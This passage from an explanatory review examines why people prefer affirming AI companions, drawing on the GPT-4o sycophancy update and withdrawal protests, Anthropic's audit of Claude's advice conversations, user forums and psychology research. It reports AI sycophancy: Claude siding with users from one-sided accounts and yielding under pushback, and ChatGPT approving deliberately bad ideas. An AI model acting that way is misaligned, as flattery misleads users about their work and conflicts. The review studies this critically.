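That may partly explain why the test results and the public reaction differed, but the backlash against the flattery came within days. It seems at least as likely that the typical user liked the update slightly while a minority disliked it intensely and said so online. An average from an A/B test would hide such a minority. The update also bundled several changes, so people in the test may have liked the better memory and put up with the flattery. Neither the A/B test nor the backlash shows whether most users wanted a more sycophantic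 model.

### The protests when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts. The company removed it from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026. The version of GPT-4o that protesters wanted back still had a reputation for pleasing people, though it was not the April update, which had lasted only a few days.

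Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described relying on it, often for work, with 6% doing both. One user wrote of a companion named Rui, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Others complained that GPT-5 was less creative or ignored their emotions.

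*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers 61,846 posts from a longer period, August 2025 to March 2026. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. A post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust and continuity of the relationship | 37% |
| Style of interaction and quality of replies | 31% |
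| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider social and ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised support and shared history | 11% |

These shares are approximate. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts, and Wu has so far checked how it sorted the reasons in only 200 of them, using one human coder and five AI models.

The categories don't include affirmation, but it is probably part of what people meant by GPT-4o's style, since users praised its empathy in many posts, though they also praised its naturalness and grasp of context. OpenAI (2026) says that subscribers who wanted the model back liked its "conversational style and warmth" and needed time to move creative work to another model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), reporting on the February protests for *Fortune*, attributes them partly to the newer model's colder personality. Warmth and affirmation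 are hard to separate even in an experiment, and people posting on X don't distinguish between them.

People may also value something more because someone has taken it away. To check for this, Lai compared posts by whether they described the change in coercive terms, such as "forced". About 52% of the coercive posts also made demands about rights or choice, compared with 15% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice little or not at all. Only 31 posts used coercive terms, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Language about friendship and grief was no more common in the coercive posts. Resentment at the forced switch therefore probably explains some of the demands for choice, but there is no sign that it explains the grief.

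OpenAI justified the final retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This doesn't show that the other 99.9% preferred the newer models, because only subscribers could choose GPT-4o, and they had to pick it over the default. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users by late 2025, so 0.1% could be several hundred thousand people.

The people who protested in public were a much smaller group. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, which posted about ten times each on average, and Lai's came from only 381. A petition to save the model drew over 21,000 signatures, according to *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model* (Small, 2026). These protests are good evidence that some people become strongly attached to a particular model, and of the reasons they give for it, but not of how common such attachment is. Similarly, the mockery of the April update shows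 that flattery puts some users off, but not how many. The users in OpenAI's A/B test may have been more typical, but they didn't have to explain what they liked.

### When users argue with the advice

Some users complain during the conversation by disputing the AI's reply. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined how Claude responds. The company sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

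Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Claude often agreed that the other person was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It also helped users see romantic interest in ordinary friendliness when they asked it to.

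Anthropic links Claude's high rate of sycophancy in relationship conversations to pushback. Users disputed Claude's view in 21% of these conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. Some of this gap may come from the grading, since Claude can only back down if a user challenges it.

The extra pushback can't explain much of the difference between subjects, though. If pushback raised the rate from 9% to 18% on every subject, a rise in pushback from 15% to 21% would add only about half a percentage point, but relationship conversations were 16 points above the overall rate. Claude may give way more easily on this subject, or the one-sided story may matter more than the arguing. Claude has only the woman's account of the birthday lunch, not her sister's, whether or not she argues.

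Pushback also gives some idea of what users want. In about four out of five relationship conversations, users did not dispute Claude's view. Some had already received the affirmation they hoped for, but most of these conversations were not sycophantic, so many users apparently accepted a reply that didn't simply take their side. Accepting a reply is weaker evidence of preference than choosing it, since a dissatisfied user can just leave. Some pushback is also reasonable, such as when a user corrects a misunderstanding.

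Anthropic used the patterns it found to write artificial relationship conversations for training. Claude produced two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for Claude's behaviour, not by whether users would approve. Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained partly in this way, was sycophantic about half as often on relationship questions as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

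The halved rate comes from a deliberately difficult test. Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, gave the new model the opening part as if it had written those replies itself, and graded how it continued. Those earlier replies make it harder for the model to change course. The result doesn't show that the 25% rate in ordinary conversations fell by half. Anthropic doesn't credit the new training data with the whole improvement, because other things had also changed between the two models. It also doesn't report whether users liked the franker replies, which would have been a useful test of whether people prefer affirmation.

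### How users notice sycophancy, and what they think of it

Regular users have more chances to notice that an AI is siding with them than participants in an experiment do. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT between July and December 2025.

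Some users recognised sycophancy from stock phrases, such as praise for every question. Others tested for it. One person planning a start-up with ChatGPT proposed deliberately bad business ideas, and it approved all of them. Users also put the same question to other chatbots, or reworded it to see whether the answer changed with their apparent opinion. Some pretended to be somebody else, as the woman could by retelling the quarrel as if she were her sister.

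Many users who noticed the flattery resented it. They said they couldn't trust praise from a system that praised everything, and one had abandoned a project after concluding that their confidence in it rested on flattery. Others told ChatGPT to challenge them, stopped discussing personal matters with it, or moved to a competitor. A few skipped the compliments and read only the answer. A thumbs-up from one of these users would still count in favour of the compliments as well as the answer.

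Other users valued the affirmation, particularly people who were isolated, had been through trauma or were struggling with their mental health. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. One compared it to "unconditional positive regard", the psychotherapist Carl Rogers' term for accepting a client without judgment. A therapist can do this without agreeing with the client, so some of these users may have valued having their feelings accepted more than having their views endorsed.

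Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of the discussion was negative about sycophancy and related behaviour and 10% was positive. These figures are too unreliable to show that users are evenly divided. They come from counting words with positive or negative associations, which can misread sarcasm. The search terms also included general words such as "letter", "press" and "upset", so some of the discussion may have had little to do with sycophancy. The forum's members are probably younger and more interested in technology than most users, and people who like to test chatbots are more likely to join. The written accounts are more useful than the percentages. In them, people who resent sycophancy often wanted an accurate judgment of their work or ideas, while those who appreciate it often wanted comfort.

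## Do people prefer affirmation because it makes them feel understood?

Feeling understood is probably a large part of the appeal. People who talk to an affirming AI report feeling more understood and cared for than people who talk to a neutral one, although they don't find it more informative. But people also tend to feel understood by anyone who agrees with them, and researchers haven't yet varied how well an AI understands its users separately from whether it agrees with them.

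### From disclosure to closeness

The best-known psychological account of how people become close is the intimacy process model, which Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver published in 1988. It has four steps:

1. One person discloses something personal, such as a fear or a hurt feeling.
2. The other person responds.
3. The first person interprets the response and feels understood, valued and cared for, or doesn't.
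4. If they do, they feel closer to the other person and are likely to disclose more next time.

Psychologists call the feeling in the third step *perceived responsiveness*. Closeness depends on whether the other person seems responsive, and a husband who understands his wife perfectly but only grunts in reply will not. *Intimacy as an interpersonal process* (1998) tested the model with diaries that people kept for one or two weeks. After each social interaction, they recorded how much each side had disclosed, how responsive the other person seemed and how intimate the interaction felt.

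Affirmation occurs at the second step and has its effect at the third. In the quarrel over the birthday lunch, the woman tells the AI that she feels awful. "That sounds so painful" suggests that the AI cares. "You were right to speak up" suggests that it values her judgment. "You're the one who holds this family together" sounds as if it comes from someone who knows her well, although the AI has no evidence that it is true.

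Reis and Shaver's word for "valued" was "validated", which can be confusing because in everyday speech, validating people often means telling them they are right. But a listener can take someone's feelings and point of view seriously while disagreeing, and that may be enough for the person to feel valued.

People can feel understood by a program that doesn't understand them. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, describe ELIZA, a 1966 program that followed a script to rephrase whatever people typed. Some users felt that it understood them and asked for time alone with it. But a positive tone isn't always enough to make people feel understood. Smith and colleagues also describe an experiment in which people spent 20 minutes with a person face to face, a person online or a Replika chatbot. The chatbot conversations were the most positive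 in tone, but people found the human partners more responsive and more likable. Smith and colleagues suggest that people value approval less from a partner that never withholds it.

Recent experiments suggest that the model also applies to chatbots. In *Can humans feel connected to AI?*, Telari, Gabbiadini and Riva (2026) had 163 people chat with a chatbot that was either warm and empathic, factual and unemotional, or on its default settings. People felt closest to the warm one. In a second experiment, 158 people chatted with a chatbot that either made small talk or asked deep personal questions. The deep questions led people to disclose more. More disclosure was linked to seeing the chatbot as more responsive, which was in turn linked to feeling closer to it. The participants were mostly young Italian adults, and the chats in the first experiment lasted eight minutes, according to *Psychologists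 pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* (Dolan, 2026).

However, Telari and colleagues varied the chatbot's warmth, not how much it agreed with people. The warm chatbot may also have agreed more, but the results suggest that a chatbot can create some closeness without being told to take the user's side. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) describes an experiment that separated two kinds of empathy: signs that the AI understood someone's thoughts and feelings, and signs that it shared those feelings. Each made people feel closer to the AI by a similar amount. Displays of understanding therefore seem to have some appeal apart from displays of emotion.

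### What people want from friends, and what an affirming AI provides

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the link to affirmation more directly in the first two of their five studies. In Study 1, 228 American adults described a personal situation they wanted advice about. Some, chosen at random, named a person they would normally talk to about it and rated how important it would be to get each of four kinds of support from that person. The others rated how important it would be to get each kind from an AI chatbot. In Study 2, another 391 adults discussed their situation with an affirming or a neutral AI, then rated how much of each kind of support it had given them.

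The results are in units of Cohen's d, which expresses the gap between two groups relative to how much individuals vary:

d = (average of group A − average of group B) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose the affirming AI averages 5.7 for emotional support, the neutral AI averages 5.0, and ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3. Then d is 0.7 ÷ 1.3, or 0.54. These ratings are invented, but Ibrahim and colleagues did find a d of 0.54. By convention, researchers call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

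| Kind of support | Study 1: how much more people wanted it from someone close than from AI | Study 2: how much more the affirming AI provided than the neutral one |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation and recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence and clarity about what to do) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Informational (practical advice and new perspectives) | −0.04, no clear difference | 0.07, no clear difference |

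If you picked one person at random from each group in Study 2, the one with the affirming AI would give the higher rating about 65% of the time for emotional support, about 70% for esteem support, and 52% for informational support, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. With 391 people, a small difference in informational support could have gone undetected, but one as large as the difference in emotional support is very unlikely.

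People therefore seem to like affirmation mainly as personal support, and they don't seem to mistake it for better information. This fits the reasons people gave in the choice experiment, where those who picked the affirming AI were the most likely to say it understood them best.

The high esteem rating mostly confirms that the affirming AI followed its instructions, because it was told to validate people and esteem support includes validation. The emotional result is more informative, because an AI could show understanding and care without agreeing. But removing validating language from the neutral AI may also have removed simple sympathy, in which case agreement explains less of the gap.

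In Study 1, people said they wanted understanding and recognition far more from those close to them than from an AI. Feeling understood may therefore be something they discover while using an affirming AI, rather than their reason for opening it. The woman might ask ChatGPT how to word a message to her sister, then keep talking because she feels understood.

### Why mediation analysis doesn't settle the cause

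Researchers often use mediation analysis to find out why an AI has some effect. It estimates how much of the effect passes through an intermediate step. Ibrahim and colleagues used this method in a three-week study. Participants with the affirming AI were more inclined to seek advice from it, relative to friends and family, than those with the neutral AI, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale.

The analysis multiplies two numbers: how much the affirming AI raised the feeling of being understood, and how strongly that feeling went with a preference for the AI among people who had used the same version. If affirmation raised the feeling by 0.5 points, and each extra point went with 0.44 points more preference, the indirect effect would be 0.5 × 0.44 = 0.22. The 0.5 and 0.44 are invented, but 0.22 is the actual indirect effect. The total effect was 0.37, so Ibrahim and colleagues report that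 feeling understood mediated 59% of it.

The first number is trustworthy because it comes from random assignment, but the second is only a correlation because nobody randomly assigned people to feel understood. Someone who likes chatbots in general may say both that the AI understands them and that they would ask it for advice. Someone who has come to rely on the AI for other reasons may conclude that it must understand them. In either case, feeling understood would appear to have an effect it didn't have.

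In the same analysis, perceived helpfulness mediated 48% of the effect and good mood 34%. Adding feeling understood brings the total to 141%, so the three can't be separate portions of one effect. People who feel understood also tend to find a conversation helpful and enjoy it, so the percentages probably overlap. Greater certainty did not account for the preference, which makes it less likely that people turned to the affirming AI because it settled their doubts.

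Telari and colleagues' evidence that disclosure leads to closeness through responsiveness has the same weakness. They assigned people to deep or shallow questions, but the link between responsiveness and closeness was again a correlation.

### The effect of an AI label

A better approach is to change how people interpret a reply while keeping its words the same. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation and received a reply from a person or an AI. Replies were sometimes labeled with the wrong source, to separate who wrote a reply from who participants thought had written it.

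People felt more heard by the AI's replies than by the human ones, but they felt less heard by any reply labelled as AI. These effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by both when the labels were accurate, according to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*. Outside raters thought the AI was better at sticking to emotional support, while the human responders were quicker to offer practical suggestions. Part of the AI's advantage may therefore have come from holding back suggestions rather than from agreeing.

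Later results mostly support the label effect, though not in every setting. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, describe a replication in which an AI wrote every reply and people still found those labelled as human more empathic. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports that a human label raised perceived empathy (d = 0.27). Kleinert and colleagues (2026) found that AI was better than people at creating closeness in emotional conversations, but only when it was labelled as human. Folk, Yu and Dunn, in *Can Chatbots Ever Provide More Social Connection Than Humans?*, found no penalty for the chatbot label. In their experiments, 801 people shared good news with a partner they believed was a chatbot or a human, and only the partner's supportiveness affected how they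 felt afterwards. People may care less about who is listening when they share good news than when they are in trouble.

The label effect can't explain why people prefer one AI to another, since they know both are AI, but it does show that feeling heard depends on more than the words. Interviews in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026) suggest that the part of perceived responsiveness that suffers is feeling cared for. Participants doubted that chatbots could care about them, but many still felt understood, particularly when a chatbot remembered details or noticed a feeling they hadn't mentioned. One participant seemed to treat understanding and validation as almost the same thing, saying that an empathic chatbot would "understand what I'm going through and kind of validate what I'm going through".

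Wenger and colleagues also found that people don't always choose what makes them feel most heard. In their first three experiments, participants imagined a series of events, such as a father's sudden death or, in the third experiment, sometimes a happy occasion. Before each reply, they chose whether it would come from a human or an AI. They picked the human 57% to 62% of the time, even though the AI replies they received made them feel more comforted, cared for and validated. The AI replies scored 0.84 points higher in the second experiment, probably on a seven-point scale, but only 0.21 higher in the third, which used selected high-quality human replies, some by trained crisis responders. People may want to be heard by a person, even if the reply is less comforting. If so, an affirming AI could make its users feel very well understood and still not be their first choice.

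### Understanding is different from agreeing

Understanding someone is different from agreeing with them. The woman's oldest friend, who has watched her organise every family event for ten years, might know exactly why she snapped and still think the remark was cruel. A stranger on a train might half listen for a minute and say "good for you" without understanding much.

People often confuse being affirmed with being understood. *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening* (Ren and Schaumberg, 2024) reports 11 studies with 3,396 adults. In the first, described in *Disagreement is often mistaken for bad listening* (Young, 2024), students gave their views on campus life to an actor trained to listen attentively. Afterwards, they saw a form on which the listener supposedly strongly agreed or strongly disagreed with them. The listening had been equally attentive in both groups, but students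 thought the listener had listened better if the form expressed agreement.

In another of the studies, people even rated inattentive reviewers who agreed with them as better listeners than attentive reviewers who didn't. Ren and Schaumberg think people assume their own views are right, and so infer that anyone who disagrees can't have been listening properly. An affirming AI would benefit from the same assumption. If the woman is sure that her sister was late on purpose, an AI that doubts it will seem to have missed the point.

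Good listening can make up for disagreement, though. In *Listening Across the Divide*, Saluk, Itzchakov and colleagues (2026) asked 492 people to recall a conversation with a colleague who had listened very well or only moderately well, and who had agreed or disagreed with them. The table shows how good people felt about these conversations, on a scale from 1 to 9.

| | Colleague agreed | Colleague disagreed |
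|---|---|---|
| Listened very well | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Listened moderately well | 4.7 | 3.3 |

Recalled conversations may differ in many other ways, so Saluk and colleagues also ran live ones. In eight-minute video calls, 205 students discussed a policy on student jobs with a trained listener. Some listeners restated the student's view, disagreed with it and invited the student to go on. Others listened less actively and briefly agreed or disagreed. Students felt better, and closer to the listener, after good listening with disagreement than after moderate listening with agreement. When the listening was moderate, agreement made no clear difference.

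This is encouraging for anyone who wants to build a less affirming companion, but the more relevant comparison is between good listening with agreement and good listening without it, because the affirming AIs in experiments also respond to what people tell them. In the recalled conversations, agreement still added 1.3 points when the listening was good. Saluk and colleagues didn't include good listening with agreement in the live calls. A policy on student jobs is also much less personal than whether you were cruel to your sister.

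Common survey questions make it harder to tell feeling understood from being agreed with. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to an affirming AI about a real conflict. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The warning lowered their trust in the AI and made them slightly less likely to say they would return, but it didn't reliably make the AI seem less responsive.

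The responsiveness score averaged six questions about how far the chatbot made people feel understood, validated, affirmed, seen, accepted and cared for. People may still feel understood when they know the AI would agree with anyone, but the score is not clear evidence of this, because someone who has just heard that they were right can truthfully report feeling "affirmed" despite the banner's warning. Willingness to return dropped without a matching drop in responsiveness, which suggests that people consider more than how understood they feel. They may also care whether the AI's approval means anything.

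### How to separate them

A study by Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, compares how well understood people felt with how accurately an AI companion estimated their feelings. Over two weeks, 19 adults told the AI about events in their lives in 1,093 sessions. Each time, the AI estimated how pleasant or unpleasant the person felt, among other things, and the person gave their own rating without seeing the estimate. The initial estimates were off by an average of 1.2 points on a nine-point scale. The size of the error had little to do with how well understood people felt. In interviews, people said they felt understood when the AI asked clarifying questions and acknowledged their emotions before it gave advice.

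This fits the idea that feeling understood can differ from being understood, but it is weak evidence. The sample was tiny, and understanding someone's situation involves much more than guessing a number for their mood. Quan and colleagues also didn't vary the AI's accuracy or whether it agreed with people.

A proper test would vary both. Before the chat, participants could privately tell the researchers what had upset them most. Suppose the woman writes that it was watching her father look at the door. The researchers would then assign her to one of four replies:

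| | Takes her side | Disagrees with her |
|---|---|---|
| Understands her | "It hurt to see your father waiting. You were right to say something." | "It hurt to see your father waiting. But it was unfair to say that in front of everyone." |
| Misunderstands her | "It hurt to have your cooking go to waste. You were right to say something." | "It hurt to have your cooking go to waste. But it was unfair to say that in front of everyone." |

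All four replies offer sympathy and are similar in tone and length. Participants would answer separate questions about whether the AI understood what upset them, agreed with them and seemed to care. In a second version, each person would try several of the AIs and choose one to continue with. If people mainly want understanding, they should choose the AI that understands but disagrees over the one that misunderstands but agrees, and the reverse if they mainly want agreement.

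Ren and Schaumberg's comparison of attentive and inattentive reviewers comes closest to this, but attention isn't the same as accuracy, and the speakers rated the reviewers without choosing between them. Their method of revealing agreement late would be useful here too. The AI could summarise what the woman is upset about, have her rate how well it understood her, and then give its verdict on the quarrel. She would then rate its understanding again. Because the summary would be the same, it couldn't explain a change in her score. A comparison group that rated twice without hearing a verdict would show how much scores change anyway, and any further change would be the effect of the verdict.

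## What other motives lead people to affirming companions?

People may also like affirming companions because praise feels good, because an AI won't judge or reject them, or because nobody else gives them enough support. The evidence is strongest for the pleasure of praise. The other two reasons help explain why people talk to an AI at all, but not why they prefer one that takes their side. People also want others to see them as they see themselves, which should make some people dislike constant praise.

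### Praise that people know is insincere

Psychologists call the desire to see oneself positively *self-enhancement*. Kwang and Swann (2010) point out in *Do People Embrace Praise Even When They Feel Unworthy* that people tend to credit themselves for their successes, blame circumstances for their failures and expect a better future than the average person's. Affirmation serves this desire directly. When the woman who quarrelled with her sister reads "You're the one who holds this family together", she sees herself more positively, whether or not the AI has understood her.

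In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether praise from a computer affects people even when it carries no information. Forty-one people did a task with a computer that gave each of them sincere praise, flattery or generic feedback. People in the flattery group knew that the computer would praise them whatever they did. They still felt better, thought they had performed better and liked the computer more than people who got generic feedback, and they responded much like those who got sincere praise. Nass and Corina Yen later described this kind of flattery in *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, where they write that participants thought the flattering computer was as smart as an accurate one, although the researchers had told them it couldn't evaluate their work.

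With only about 14 people in each group, Fogg and Nass could have missed a moderate difference between flattery and sincere praise. The difference between flattery and generic feedback is more convincing. Feeling understood probably doesn't explain it, because praise that ignores what you did doesn't show understanding. The experiment is therefore good evidence that praise is appealing in itself. But the praise was for performance on a task, and people may be warier of a computer that approves of how they treat their family.

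Flattery can also work when the flatterer obviously wants something. In experiments by Elaine Chan and Jaideep Sengupta (HKUST, 2010), people read a department store's leaflet that complimented their fashion sense. Readers who had five seconds to answer each question rated the store more favourably than readers who could take their time. In another experiment, people chose between a coupon for the flattering store and one for a store that hadn't flattered them. Of those who chose immediately, 54% picked the flattering store, compared with 80% of those who chose three days later.

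Chan and Sengupta think that people discount flattery when they stop to consider it, but that the pleasant feeling outlasts the discounting. Alternatively, the flattering leaflet in their study may simply have been easier to remember. If Chan and Sengupta's explanation is right, ratings people give straight after a chat may understate how much flattery attracts them.

Many people don't notice flattery, so they don't discount it. According to Vonk's encyclopedia entry *Ingratiation*, observers quickly spot when someone is ingratiating, but the person being flattered is less suspicious. Vonk's explanation is that people have little reason to examine a compliment they enjoy. A friend reading the chatbot's reply over the woman's shoulder would probably find it more sycophantic than she did.

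Chan and Sengupta also found that the store's flattery did not sway people who had first written about one of their own good traits, presumably because they already felt good about themselves. Researchers could use the same exercise to separate self-enhancement from the wish to feel understood. The woman could, for example, write for five minutes about a time she was a good daughter, then try an affirming and a neutral AI. The exercise should reduce the affirming AI's advantage if she wants to feel good about herself, but make little difference if she wants someone to understand what happened at the lunch.

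### Praise that doesn't fit

The psychologist William Swann's theory of *self-verification* holds instead that people want others to see them as they see themselves, even if they see themselves negatively. A stable self-image helps people predict how others will treat them and decide how to act, so praise that contradicts it can be unsettling.

*The Saboteur Within* (Ashokkumar and Swann, 2020) describes an experiment in which people chose whether to meet someone who had evaluated them favourably or someone who had evaluated them unfavourably. People with negative self-views tended to choose the critic. Recordings of them thinking aloud showed that they liked the praise at first but then began to doubt it. One said the critic "seems to know more about me". *The self and identity negotiation* mentions more than a dozen replications in different laboratories.

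The remark about the critic shows that self-verification can overlap with the wish to feel understood. If the woman believes she is difficult and quick to anger, an AI that calls her the heart of the family may seem not to know her at all.

These second thoughts take time and attention. People with negative self-views picked the favourable evaluator, like everyone else, when they had to choose quickly or keep a phone number in mind while choosing. A thumbs-up clicked within seconds may therefore reflect only the first reaction.

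The kind of relationship matters too. Married people with negative self-views were less committed to spouses who thought highly of them, but people who were still dating preferred admiring partners whatever they thought of themselves. Kwang and Swann attribute this difference to the risk of rejection. A critical partner may be about to leave, so people put up with praise they don't believe until they feel secure. AI companions are unusual because a user may be confident after only a day that the companion won't leave. If security explains the difference, users with low self-regard might tire of an admiring AI sooner than of an admiring new partner.

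Kwang and Swann combined the results of earlier studies and found that self-enhancement and self-verification are both real motives but affect different responses. According to a summary by Seih and colleagues (2013), feelings followed self-enhancement, while judgements, such as how accurate an evaluation was, followed self-verification. People with negative self-views felt better after praise than after criticism, even though the praise didn't match their opinion of themselves. The same user could therefore rate a companion that always praises them high for enjoyment but low for accuracy.

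For anyone with a positive self-view, the two theories make the same prediction, which is that they will like praise. Only people with negative self-views can show which motive is at work. Suppose that users rated two AIs as follows (the numbers are invented):

| | Praising AI | Critical AI | Advantage of praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with positive self-views | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Users with negative self-views | 5 | 5 | 0 |

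With equal numbers in each group, praise has an average advantage of one point, which indicates self-enhancement. The two-point difference between the groups indicates self-verification. Both motives are present here, but someone who looked only at the average would conclude that people like praise and miss that half of them have no preference for it.

The main results on affirming AI are averages of this kind, so they can't settle whether self-verification applies to AI companions. No personal trait that Cheng and colleagues measured reliably changed the effect of affirmation on ratings, but self-verification depends on narrower beliefs about oneself. Swann, Pelham and Krull (1989), in *Agreeable Fancy or Disagreeable Truth*, found that people sought favourable feedback about their perceived strengths and unfavourable feedback about their perceived weaknesses, regardless of their overall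 self-esteem. The woman might enjoy hearing that she is well organised but dislike hearing that she is patient. A good test would be to ask users how they see themselves on a particular trait and then have the AI praise or criticise them on it.

Such a test would also have to specify what "affirming" means. If the woman writes "I ruin every family occasion", an AI can affirm her by disagreeing or affirm her belief by agreeing. The first reply serves self-enhancement and the second serves self-verification. Ashokkumar and Swann suggest combining them by accepting that the person has faults and then pointing out their strengths, which they think would make the praise easier for people with low self-esteem to accept. For example, an AI could reply, "You did lose your temper, and you were also the one who got everyone to the table."

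### No judgement and nothing owed

Regular users of AI companions often say they like how easy and safe it is to talk to them. In *She's Like a Person but Better*, Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 Replika users and 101 ChatGPT users, who each used their chatbot for more than three hours a week, and then interviewed 15 people from each group.

Some users turn to AI companions because they can admit a weakness without losing anyone's good opinion. A manager turned to ChatGPT when he was "too embarrassed to admit" that he didn't know something at work. Another user liked being able to ask "But why?" for twelve hours a day, which no human would tolerate. A woman whose disability kept her mostly at home valued Replika because it probably wouldn't reject her or walk away.

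Users can also control a companion in ways they could never control a person. One woman asked her Replika whether loving her unconditionally meant it should advise her to delete the app. It replied that it wanted to go on vacation for a week or two. She was heartbroken and begged for forgiveness, then erased the conversation from its memory.

AI companions require little in return, which Manoli and colleagues count among their attractions. One man stopped looking for human dates because Replika gave him what he needed "without the hassle". But some users take on duties anyway. The woman with the disability regularly backed up her Replika's chats because she felt she had obligations as the partner with a body.

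An AI companion may offer safety from judgment, but other people might still judge users for having one. About a third of those interviewed reported negative consequences, including shame about the relationship. One man said he wouldn't be comfortable telling his family and friends, because they would think he was crazy.

Ease and safety are good reasons to talk to an AI instead of a person, but weaker reasons to prefer an affirming AI to a neutral one. A neutral AI is just as available and requires just as little in return. It doesn't pass judgement either, and its silence probably doesn't feel like criticism, since people often take silence as approval. If people wanted only safety, the neutral AI should have done about as well as the affirming one in the choice experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, but the affirming AI got more than twice as many votes.

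Researchers could test this more directly by telling half the participants that a stranger would read the chat afterwards. If safety draws people to AI, fewer of those participants should want to discuss something embarrassing with it. But among those who went ahead, the affirming AI's lead over the neutral one should stay about the same.

### Users who want pushback

Some of the most attached users don't want a companion that agrees with everything. *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (Lee, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 13 people who have AI companions, a survey of 43, and 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with romantic AI companions. Five of the 13 interviewees valued having somewhere to talk without judgement. But three participants in the interviews and survey described being "called out" by their companion as a milestone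 in the relationship. Another was pleased that her companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic" after the change to GPT-5.

Other users wanted signs of independence. While some people wrote detailed instructions for their companion's personality, others preferred to discover it gradually, and some let the companion choose its own name. One user said theirs had "a mind of her own". A Replika user in the study by Manoli and colleagues saw a danger in a partner that echoes you, because it "removes the element of growth from a mutual relationship".

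Lee and colleagues suggest that an AI may seem more authentic if it sometimes disagrees. Its approval would also mean more, because users would know it could have objected. So people can want some pushback and still enjoy affirmation. To test this, researchers could have an AI challenge some users early in a conversation and agree with others throughout, then give both groups the same compliment. If disagreement makes later approval mean more, the compliment should please the first group more. If people just enjoy praise, the earlier challenge shouldn't make the compliment more pleasing, and might make it less so.

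These users also kept much control over their independent companions. When an update changed a companion's behaviour, many tried to restore the old behaviour with code words, saved memories or new instructions, or moved the companion to another company's model. They may want a companion that can surprise them within limits they set.

Interviews are a good way to discover motives like these, which a questionnaire about satisfaction would probably miss, but they can't show how common the motives are. Lee and colleagues recruited mostly from communities of people with AI companions, and Manoli and colleagues chose heavy users, so people who tried a companion and got bored are largely missing. Neither study varied how affirming the AI was.

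People can also be wrong about why they like something. Nass and Yen describe an experiment in which a computer taught the same material in a male or a female voice. Participants thought the female voice taught love and relationships better, and the male voice taught technical subjects better. When asked afterwards, they all said the apparent gender of the voice had made no difference. A user who says she likes her companion because it never judges her may be right, but she may also like the praise and find it easier to tell an interviewer about the lack of judgement.

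### Too little support from other people

Some people may turn to an AI because they aren't getting enough support elsewhere. One man in the interviews by Manoli and colleagues started using Replika when he was lonely after separating from his wife. Another began confiding in ChatGPT after moving to a city where he felt isolated. Nearly all the Replika users said they would prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, although many didn't think they had to choose.

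People can lack support without being alone. Six of the 13 people whom Lee and colleagues interviewed said that AI met emotional needs that their social circles didn't, and at least five had a human partner. None had set out to find a romantic relationship with an AI, and they had first used it for things like job applications and creative writing. Unmet needs may better explain why they continued the relationship than why they started using AI.

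Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026), in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, surveyed 666 Chinese users of AI companions and similar chatbots. They asked how well the AI met three needs that many psychologists consider basic: autonomy (feeling free to be yourself), relatedness (feeling connected) and competence (feeling capable). They also measured dependence, with statements about failing to cut down, for example, or feeling anxious without the AI. People whose needs the AI met more fully were more dependent on it, and this link was stronger among lonelier people. Its strength was roughly:

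slope = 0.32 + 0.09 × loneliness

Each additional standard deviation of need satisfaction was associated with 0.41 standard deviations more dependence among users one standard deviation lonelier than average, compared with 0.23 among users one standard deviation less lonely than average.

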